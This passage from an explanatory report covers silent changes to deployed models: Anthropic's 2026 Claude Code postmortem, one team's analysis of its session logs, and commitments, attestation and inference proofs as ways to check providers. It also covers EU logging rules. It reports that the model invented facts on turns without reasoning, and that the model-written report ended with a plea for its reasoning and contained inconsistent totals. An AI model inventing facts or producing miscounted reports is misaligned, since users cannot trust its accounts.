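| The manifest and model name are the same, and the same model on another platform is unaffected | A fault in the serving stack | Different provider instructions on each platform |
| Some accounts get different behaviour, even with memory off | A gradual rollout or an experiment | Routing by region or subscription |
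| The difference disappears when the user turns memory off | Stored notes about the user | Other settings that changed at the same time |
| The app changed and the API didn't | The app's prompt, tools or safeguards | Different weights in the app |
| The app and the API changed together | New weights or a shared serving fault | The same new instructions in both |

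## The Claude Code decline of early 2026

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, which runs on the user's computer. Unlike the server faults of 2025, these changes were probably visible in customers' requests, so a user who kept records of those requests could have noticed them.

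### Three changes in seven weeks

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April 2026, gives the dates and causes of the decline. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

| | Reasoning effort | Earlier reasoning | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Default lowered from high to medium | Deleted on every turn after an idle hour | Word limits added to the system prompt |
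| Dates | 4 March to 7 April | 26 March to 10 April | 16 to 20 April |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| Announced at the time | Yes | No | No |
| Checks beforehand | Internal evaluations, which showed a slight loss | Human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, use by staff | Several weeks of internal testing, which showed no loss |

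At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic explained the new default in a dialog box and in Claude Code's release notes. Users soon complained that the product felt less intelligent, so Anthropic made the effort setting more prominent, but most people kept the default. In a Hacker News discussion with Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, one user reported losing perhaps a day of work before learning about the change, even though Anthropic had announced it.

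The postmortem dates the reversal to 7 April, but according to the release notes, that day's update restored high effort only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people using an API key or another company's cloud. The notes list the change from medium to high for Pro and Max subscribers on the two 4.6 models under version 2.1.117, which Anthropic released on 22 April. Individual subscribers seem to have waited 15 days longer than the postmortem implies.

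The second change began as an attempt to save tokens. Claude Code resends the conversation, including the model's earlier reasoning, with every request. Reading it from Anthropic's cache is cheap, but the cache expires after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns after an hour pays for the whole conversation again. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Cherny gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation, which would use up much of a Pro subscriber's allowance.

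Anthropic meant Claude Code to drop the old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, every later request in that session included an instruction for the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current task was lost. The model still had a record of its edits but not of its reasons for making them. The deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes explains complaints about usage allowances running out too fast.

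Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are routine for some users. In a note on the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions he had left open for an hour or more, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal version queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so testing the public version didn't reveal it either. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When it later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

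The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. Its staff had already used these limits for some time. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), a reading of leaked code dated 1 April, found them in the employees' version of the prompt, while the public version only had an instruction to be "extra concise". *Design Patterns, Tradeoffs, and Clever Tricks* quotes a comment in the same code that numeric limits cut output by about 1.2 percent more than a request to be concise, and that only employees had them, "to measure quality impact first".

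So Anthropic had planned the right test, but its set of evaluations was too narrow. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The postmortem doesn't give the number of runs or evaluations. With many evaluations, one could show such a drop by chance, though this is less likely when two models show it. Reliably detecting a drop of this size takes roughly 3,000 runs per version, so a smaller test could easily have missed it.

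All three changes were meant to reduce the number of tokens Anthropic's servers had to process. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links them to an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity, while Anthropic cites speed and users' allowances. Both explanations could be true, and the postmortem gives no figures showing which mattered more.

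### Evidence from one team's session files

Claude Code saves a file on the user's disk recording each session. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev describes as a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of such files on GitHub. The data came from Ben Vanik, who posted the full report as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). The report covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

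Claude read 6.6 files per edit in the first two weeks and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent. Vanik interrupted Claude 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls at first, 5.9 times after 8 March and 11.4 times in the last nine days.

The report attributes the decline to a reduction in the model's reasoning. On 5 March, the text of the reasoning began to disappear from the files, and by 12 March it was gone completely. The share of hidden reasoning passed one half on 8 March, the day a user independently reported a decline in quality. Each hidden block still carried a signature, a coded string whose length correlated with the length of the reasoning (0.97 across 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text). By this measure, the median length of the reasoning had already fallen by 67 percent in late February. The report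 concludes that hiding the text had kept users from noticing the reduction.

Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned, and saved the time needed to write summaries. He pointed to two other changes. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, with the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February. It had then lowered the default effort, on 3 March by his account.

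The weekly figures favour Cherny on the timing:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes that week |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | Data start on 30 January |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Medium effort; reasoning text starts to disappear |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Reasoning text gone by 12 March |
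| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Reasoning-deletion bug |
| 30 March | 1.6 | Data end on 1 April |

Even without the very high first figure, which covers only three days, the ratio fell by 4.7, and 3.1 of that came before March. Neither hiding the reasoning nor any of the changes in Anthropic's postmortem can have caused that earlier fall. Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but it arrived with new weights, and their effects can't be separated using the files. Running Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off would have helped to separate them, and Claude Code had a setting for this.

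Cherny himself later found some evidence against adaptive thinking. A user sent him transcripts of bad sessions, and he read five. Every request was set to high effort, but the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service. On turns with deep reasoning, its answers were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off as a temporary fix. One user found that this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts soon reported similar failures with it off. Five transcripts are too few to settle this, but the postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so its list of causes may be incomplete.

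Cherny's claim about the display is harder to check. *source dump of claude code*, a copy of the leaked program, contains a comment stating that hidden blocks "have no model-visible content". Taken literally, the comment would mean that hiding the reasoning also kept the model from rereading it on later turns. But the comment may just be badly worded, and only Anthropic can see what the model received.

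### Problems with the log analysis

Vanik was also using Claude Code very differently by March. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, with agents that started other agents. The mix of tasks therefore changed along with the product, and some tasks need less reading per edit than others. A fair comparison would have repeated February's tasks in March.

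According to the report, API requests rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, and most of the increase was waste caused by the decline. The February figure must be far too low, because Vanik sent 5,608 prompts that month and each would need at least one request. Without a reliable figure for February, the estimate of waste has no basis.

Vanik also wrote a script to catch phrases such as "good stopping point" and make the model continue working. It caught 173 in 17 days and, according to the report, none before 8 March. But he wrote the script because of the failures and added each phrase after seeing the model use it, so it was bound to find more afterwards. He could have established a proper baseline by running the finished script on the older session files.

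Claude Opus 4.6, the model under study, wrote the report, which ends with a plea from Claude to "give me back my ability to think". A model has no special access to how much reasoning its provider allows it, as the report acknowledges. The report's totals are also inconsistent. The 173 phrases add up to 149 when sorted by type and 176 when sorted by date, and 1.7 is marked as the lowest weekly ratio although the last week's is 1.6. Anyone with the files could recount the reads and edits, so those counts are more trustworthy than the report's explanation of them.

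The data end two weeks before Anthropic added the word limits, so they can't show the effect of that change. They overlap with the reasoning-deletion bug by a week, but the bug probably never affected Vanik. In the leaked code, the program skips the deletion instruction when it hides the reasoning, and his reasoning text had been hidden since 12 March. Of the three changes in the postmortem, only the lower effort setting is likely to have contributed to his figures, and only to the part of the fall after 4 March, which was the smaller part. The symptoms Laurenzo reported do "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, as InfoQ wrote, but the dates mostly don't match.

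### What the outgoing requests contained

Unlike the session files, the requests themselves appear to have shown all three changes.

The postmortem supports this for the first two changes. Claude Code sends the chosen effort level to the API as a parameter, so requests would have changed from "high" on 3 March to "medium" on 4 March. The deletion bug also worked through an instruction in each request. The postmortem calls this instruction a header, while Anthropic's documentation describes it as a strategy that the caller sets in the request. The leaked program builds it on the user's machine. A recording of both headers and body would have captured it either way. The word limits were in the system prompt, which Claude Code also sends from the user's machine.

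| Part of the request | Before | After | When a comparison would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | High | Medium | First request after the update, unless the user had chosen a level |
| Reasoning to keep | All | Only the latest turn | From the second request after an idle hour, if Claude Code was not hiding the reasoning |
| System prompt | No numeric limits | Limits of 25 and 100 words | First request after the update |

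A user who compared requests daily could have found the lower effort setting and the word limits the day each took effect. The deletion bug would have been harder to find, because it occurred only after an hour of inactivity, and an automatic check that opened a new session every morning would never have triggered it. Even then, the first request after the break was supposed to drop old reasoning, so only the next one would have shown that something was wrong. The API deleted the reasoning on Anthropic's servers, so the user's own copy of the conversation could have remained complete.

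A user who had left the effort setting blank could not have detected the lower effort from a manifest alone. The harness set the new default, so the manifest would have shown only a new harness version.

Users could record requests at the time. Vanik used a proxy, a program that sits between Claude Code and the API, to confirm that responses no longer contained reasoning text. On 16 April, the day the word limits went live, Anthropic added a setting that logs the full text of every request and response through OpenTelemetry.

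Outsiders were already tracking the prompts. The developer Mario Zechner built a tool in 2025 to compare them across versions, after noticing that edits to the prompts changed how Claude used its tools (*cchistory*, 2025). By 17 April, while the limits were in force, Piebald's *Claude Code system prompts* (2026) covered 157 versions, and its maintainers updated it within minutes of each release. A second tracker, marckrenn's *claude code changelog*, also extracts feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the program on or off. marckrenn warns that one prompt can appear in several files, so a count of changed lines can mislead.

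None of these records would have shown that the changes did harm. Someone who read the new line on 16 April might reasonably have welcomed shorter replies, and Anthropic's staff had tested it for weeks without finding a problem. But knowing what changed and when gives a user something specific to test. A user who saw "medium" in a request could have switched back to high effort and compared the results, instead of spending days counting reads and edits.

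### Anthropic's new controls and later changes

Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some users had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. In LeadDev, Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, pointed out that the postmortem came roughly seven weeks after the first change.

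Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. It built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also added guidance for its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model, since the word limits had applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as well as the wordier Opus 4.7. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release. More employees will use the exact public version of Claude Code.

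Broader evaluations directly address the word-limit failure. Having staff use the public version does less to address the deletion bug, because most command-line sessions in that version didn't show it either. Gradual releases limit the damage from a bad change but make that change harder to detect from outside. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions, with the same updates on GitHub, but it did not promise to announce every change to Claude Code's prompt, which remained unpublished.

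Anthropic employees also continued to get features first. In July, Willison reported that the company releases only the features its staff keep using. He also reported that people still review critical changes to Claude Code, while automated review handles a growing share of the rest.

InfoQ reported that a Reddit user had "independently confirmed" that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits. The public prompt had asked for concise replies before Anthropic added the limits, so the user may have found older instructions that Anthropic never said it would remove. The user also wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and found that the output improved. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of a script that targets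 five habits at once can't show which of them mattered.

Other Reddit users found that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. The postmortem doesn't discuss this. The only sign was in Claude Code's detailed logs, though recorded requests would also show it, because each request names its model.

Anthropic made a much larger change to the prompt in July, and this time discussed it publicly. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that the new Fable 5 models "want a smaller system prompt". Anthropic found no measurable loss on its internal coding evaluations, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt*. The word limits had also passed internal evaluations, so this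 result is reassuring only if the new evaluations are much broader.

Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles idle sessions again in autumn 2026, according to its release notes. On 30 October, the VS Code and desktop versions began summarising conversations of more than 200,000 tokens when the user leaves them idle. If the cache has expired by the user's next message, the model gets the summary instead of the full conversation. On 4 November, Anthropic removed a fix that had preserved earlier reasoning in some resumed conversations, and warned that Claude Code could now drop that reasoning. Both changes affect what the model remembers after a break, as the March change did, but Anthropic listed them in the release notes, where users would have had to find them among dozens of other entries.

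Two days later, Anthropic added a setting that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags from its servers. Without that setting, the program's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same, so a user who wants to know what the model received still has to record the requests.

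## Making a provider's records checkable

Claude Code's users could record its requests because the program runs on their own computers. A chat app assembles its context on the provider's servers, so only the provider has the full record. If a newspaper accuses the provider of changing the system prompt before an election, the provider can produce a log in which the prompt never changed. The log may be accurate, but if the provider can edit its logs, it could have written this one after the accusation.

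### Committing to a text before revealing it

A provider can publish the hash of a context version on the day it goes live and keep the text private. If the provider reveals the text later, anyone can hash it and check that the hashes match, so the provider can't substitute a milder prompt without being caught. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

As with the charity's hashed personal data, outsiders could test guesses against a plain hash, for instance by making small edits to a leaked prompt. To prevent this, the provider combines the text, x, with a long random number, r, before hashing:

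c = H(r, x)

It reveals r together with x. The commitment, c, is 32 bytes long and takes almost no time to compute.

The provider can also commit to each passage separately, much as a manifest lists a hash for each component. It could then publish its rules on politics, show a passage about dangerous chemicals only to an auditor, and prove that neither had changed since launch.

A dishonest provider could still commit to two prompts on the same day and later reveal the one that looks better. A public log with one current entry per product prevents that, but a log alone can't rule out that the provider is running a prompt it never committed to.

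If xAI's deployment software had published a commitment with every update in July 2025, a new commitment would have appeared at the start of the 16 hours when Grok ran with unwanted instructions. No text in the public repository would have matched it, so outsiders would have known at once that the repository was incomplete.

### Logs that can only grow

Outsiders can rely on an append-only log only if any change to an old entry leaves evidence. Most such logs achieve this with a Merkle tree. Software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, which is called the root. For a log with entries a, b, c and d:

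root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) )

Changing any entry in a log changes the root of its hash tree, so a provider that signs and publishes the root every day commits to the contents of its whole log.

To prove that c is in the log, the provider supplies H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. The checker hashes c, combines the result with H(d), then combines that with the hash of a and b and compares the outcome with the published root. A proof for a log of four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries (just under 2²⁰) therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof of similar size can show that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

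The web already relies on logs like this. In 2011, attackers obtained a false certificate for Google's sites, which let them pose as Google. Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates browsers use to verify websites' identities. Major browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it, so a certificate company gains little by issuing one in secret. System prompts lack an equivalent safeguard. The provider usually writes both the prompt and the chat app, and no independent program rejects answers produced with an unlogged prompt.

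A provider could also keep two logs and show one to auditors and the other to users. Each log would have a valid root and valid proofs, so neither group would notice anything wrong unless they compared roots. If a user and an auditor hold different signed roots for the same day, the provider's signatures prove the deception. Some systems use independent witnesses, who sign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they saw. Comparing roots takes little work, but somebody has to run the witnesses for years.

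Personalised context makes comparison harder because users' memories differ, so no single public hash can match every user's context. The provider could log the shared parts and give each user a signed receipt with a commitment to the full context. A user in a dispute could then ask the provider to open that commitment for an auditor.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a receipt is still a statement by the provider being checked. It stops the provider from changing its account later but doesn't prove that the account was true. The log also can't show who received which version. If a provider runs two prompts at once, it can log both accurately and still give every known auditor the better one.

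### Hardware that attests to its software

A process called attestation can connect a log to the software a server actually ran. When a server with suitable hardware starts, a protected part of the chip hashes the software and signs the hashes with a key that never leaves the chip. A client checks the signature, looks for the hashes in a public log, and sends its data only if both checks pass.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes such a system for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple records hashes of all the servers' code in an append-only log and promises to publish each software image within 90 days so that researchers can inspect it. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers running logged software can read it. The device thus enforces logging, as browsers do for certificates, although Apple makes both the device and the server software.

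The privacy protections in Apple's system both help and hinder auditors. Requests don't identify their sender, and they pass through a relay run by another company, so Apple's load balancer can't route a particular person's requests to a special server. This would also make it hard to give auditors a better version than other users get. But the servers delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose logging, so nobody can check later what the model received unless the user's device kept a copy.

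Attestation covers a system prompt only if the prompt is part of the software that the chip hashes. If the server fetches its prompt from a database after starting up, the company can edit the prompt without changing the attested hashes. To make such edits detectable, the attested program would have to log a hash of whatever it fetched. In Apple's design, the user's device builds the request, including the prompt and the choice of model, so less of the context comes from the server.

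Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that some of this work would run on Google Cloud. The hardware there combines Google's Titan chip, Intel processors and NVIDIA's GPUs, according to CIO Dive. Google also began offering customers a preview of attested servers with cheaper GPUs. InfoQ (2026) reported that the security company DigiCert would provide attestation independent of Google's.

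Secure hardware slows a model down much less than cryptographic proofs do, but Cai and colleagues caution that it depends heavily on specific infrastructure. Song notes that the GPU-based schemes don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That matters for Claude, since Anthropic serves some requests on TPUs.

The guarantee also depends on the chip's maker being trustworthy and on nobody tampering with the machine. According to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers. In an audit, the company under suspicion may have physical access to the servers because they are in its own building. Apple tries to reduce this risk by imaging the components before sealing each server and by having an outside observer monitor the checks. It also commissioned an independent audit of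 its controls for adding servers to the system.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

An auditor with access to the weights can rerun some requests and compare the results with what the provider served. Rounding differences make exact matches unreliable, so methods for this comparison measure how close the two runs are.

TOPLOC has the server save a compact fingerprint of the numbers the model computes internally, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. The verifier then recomputes those numbers from the finished reply, up to 100 times faster than the server generated it. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected changes to the model, the prompt and the number format with no false alarms or misses. However, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes the check as approximate and statistical, so it can't guarantee the same accuracy for every possible change.

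Token-DiFR, introduced in *DiFR* (2025), checks a reply using only its tokens. The verifier reruns the model with the same random seed, so an honest server and the verifier should nearly always pick the same next token. Within 300 output tokens, the method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999. A variant in which the provider also sends fingerprints of the model's activations needed only two tokens. Token-DiFR also detected sampling errors and simulated bugs, so a provider could use it on its own servers to look for faults like the ones that affected Claude in 2025.

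Both methods can check the whole context. If the server used a different system prompt from the one in its log, the verifier's numbers would usually differ from the server's. But the verifier needs the weights, the full context and, for Token-DiFR, the seed. A customer of a closed model has only their own part of the context. The methods are practical for open-weight models or for an auditor working at the provider's site.

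### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince someone that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first commits to its weights. For each reply, its software expresses the model's computation as an enormous set of equations and proves that the committed weights satisfy them. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof.

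| System | Model | Cost of proving | What the commitment covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | Weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use | Weights |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Weights |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | Weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule |

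The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) tested zkLLM's public release on different hardware with 2,048 input tokens and estimated about 25 minutes for a model with 32 layers. Because the hardware, models and inputs differ so much, the table gives only a rough idea of relative speed.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 alongside *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary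 processor. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that one other system had proved output from Maverick before FlashProve, and that it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

Solberg explains that by default each FlashProve proof covers a single token, the model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. The system doesn't check random sampling, and a proof still passes if the provider cuts the reply short. The 1,024-token limit is also a serious obstacle. At four characters per token, the system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2 would by itself be about 8,000 tokens long, nearly eight times the limit.

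Also, the proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On two sets of text, this version's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. Sable takes the same approach, and its version of Qwen2.5 differed at 13.7 percent of positions. To prove its replies this way, a provider would have to serve the whole-number version, which would change the model's behaviour.

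Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stopped, for contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. The checker has to know the prompt, so Sable can't be used to check a hidden one.

Song's FlashProve-Next is the only system in the table whose commitment includes hidden prompts. The provider runs its usual software and saves the intermediate results. It then proves that a random sample of steps was correct to within normal rounding error. A customer could confirm, without reading today's hidden prompt, that it is the one the provider committed to last month.

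If half of the computation is wrong, a random check misses the problem half the time, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times in search of a lucky sample would succeed with probability of at most

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about one in two trillion. However, a provider that cheats on slightly less than half of the computation can pass every time. To lower that limit to a tenth, the provider needs 691 checks where 105 were enough before, and proving costs about 6.6 times as much. Song reports no false rejections in 3.8 million measurements of honest computation. But Song is a single independent researcher, the largest fully described proof is for a very small model, and part of the argument that its fastest version keeps secrets is unfinished.

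A provider could reduce the computation any such system requires by proving only some replies. It would commit to all of them first, and an outsider would then choose 1 percent at random to be proved. If each proof took 72 times the normal GPU time, this would add 72 percent to the provider's total GPU time. If one reply in a hundred secretly came from a cheaper model, 300 proofs would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such reply. *Towards Verifiable AI* reduces the computation further by proving only a few randomly chosen paths through each reply's computation. Recording the computation takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the proof contains some of the weights, so most closed models couldn't use this method.

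### What an auditor still needs to see

A valid proof doesn't show that a reply is acceptable. Every flattering reply that GPT-4o gave in April 2025 would have had a valid proof, because it came from the model and prompt OpenAI had chosen. A new commitment, like a new manifest hash, shows only that something changed. But if the charity's scores fell while the provider's proofs still matched the old commitment to weights, prompts and sampling, the charity could look for the cause elsewhere.

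Tools on the provider's servers would still be a problem. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proof systems for language models cover only a single run of the model, so a dishonest provider could invent a search result and then prove that the model responded to it correctly. Song's system doesn't prove that tool results are true either, and its first version doesn't cover compaction.

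Someone therefore has to read the prompts and test the model, which raises the question of how much access to give an auditor. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that sending queries and reading replies isn't enough. With access to the weights, auditors can search for failures more effectively and study how the model produces them. The paper also recommends letting auditors see documentation and how the developer built and deployed the system. Each kind of access would offer different benefits to an auditor looking for silent changes.

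| Access | What it adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Can reveal a change but seldom its cause | Little beyond ordinary use |
| Log probabilities, full settings and old snapshots | More sensitive tests; comparisons of old and new models with the same context | Log probabilities reveal parts of the model's structure |
| Prompts and deployment history, in confidence | The date and wording of each edit | A leak could help attackers |
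| Weights, on the provider's premises | Reruns of sampled requests | Theft of the model |
| Users' conversations | Evidence of what real users received | Loss of privacy |

For detecting silent changes, the second and third rows of the table offer the most benefit relative to their risk. Providers have little reason to hide prompts from an auditor when skilled users can extract a new one within hours of its release. They have a much stronger reason to guard the weights, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work through a special interface or at a secure site, so that the weights never leave the provider's control.

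But the provider then controls what the auditor sees. As Pogorelec notes, an outside evaluator can't currently confirm that the model it tested is the one the public uses. Commitments could solve this. The auditor would read the prompt and test the model in confidence, then publish the matching commitments. Users would check that their replies came with proofs for the same commitments, and neither the prompt nor the weights would have to become public. This would still rely on the auditor's judgement, and an auditor who depends on the provider for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

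### What was in use by late 2026

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is in public use, though the part on Google Cloud was still a preview in the summer. Most of the other systems are research. Anthropic described FlashProve as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", and tested it on Meta's model instead of Claude. According to Pogorelec, its developers won't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match. In June 2025 Anthropic also published a design, made with the security firm Pattern Labs, that gives servers decryption keys only if their software passes attestation. Anthropic called this design "just a sketch".

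Noze concludes that, in production, a log is still the best evidence a company can show an auditor. Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to many companies' models, doesn't log requests until the customer turns logging on.

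## What laws and commitments require to be logged and disclosed

Whether a company has to keep records like the charity's depends mainly on what people use its system for and who buys it. The European Union requires automatic logging for a list of high-risk uses, and the US government can demand some records of the AI it buys. Few rules cover the system prompt of an ordinary consumer chatbot, and none of the rules described below clearly requires a provider to tell the public when it edits that prompt.

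### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The charity's assistant only explains benefits, so it would probably not count as high-risk even if the charity worked in the EU. But Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits as high-risk. Suppose a city council in the EU used a similar assistant to assess claims for help with rent. Under the Act, the firm that built and sold the assistant would be its "provider", even if it rented the model from another company. We call this firm the maker to avoid confusion with the company that runs the model.

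*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The events must be relevant to identifying risks or a "substantial modification", or to monitoring the system, either after sale or by the organisation that uses it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the match. It doesn't mention prompts, tool definitions or retrieved text.

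Because Article 12 refers to substantial modifications, it is better read as requiring logs to record some kind of context version, not only times and errors. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If someone changed "weekly" to "monthly" in the definition of the council's calculator, the assistant would wrongly refuse claims. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so the edit would very likely qualify, and the maker would then need a new assessment. A log without a context version could not reveal such an edit. No regulator has yet had to choose between the two readings, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

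Articles 19 and 26 require the maker and the council to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The maker must keep its technical documentation, including a description of relevant changes to the system, for ten years. If the logs were deleted after six months, a claimant who complained after eight months might be able to learn that the prompt had changed but not which version had handled the claim.

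Neither the maker nor the council controls text that the model's provider adds on its own servers. Article 25 requires the maker to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access the maker needs. The maker could use that agreement to demand notice of changes, though the Act doesn't require the agreement to include it.

Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, treats drift detection as one way to do this and recommends versioning data with unique identifiers. The Act doesn't specify how sensitive the monitoring must be, so a monthly test of 50 cases could seem adequate and still miss a ten-point drop.

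These requirements were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

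Technical standards could settle what a log must contain, since a maker that follows a standard recognised by the EU is presumed to comply. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging (24970), and European drafters were working on another, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which has been available since 2023. It includes a control on event logs, but each company decides what to record, so a certificate doesn't show that the company stores its prompts.

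Some researchers doubt that the usual logs would satisfy Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, says they typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over how responsibility is divided between people and the AI, which such logs don't capture. The logs would also miss an edited prompt if "inputs" meant only the user's message.

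### The EU's Code of Practice

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, whatever people use them for. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter requires signatories to update their model documentation when relevant details change and to keep old versions for ten years. The standard documentation form has fields for details such as architecture, training data and energy use, but none for a system prompt.

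The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires companies to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report should include any specification of how the company intends the model to behave, and the Code lists the system prompt as part of that specification. The Code doesn't settle which prompt the company should send when the same model is used in a chat app, a coding agent and an API.

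Signatories to the Code must update the report if they have reason to think a change has undermined their safety case. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The AI Office could therefore receive an edited prompt months after it went live. The public gets at most a summary of the report. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code.

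### State laws on frontier models

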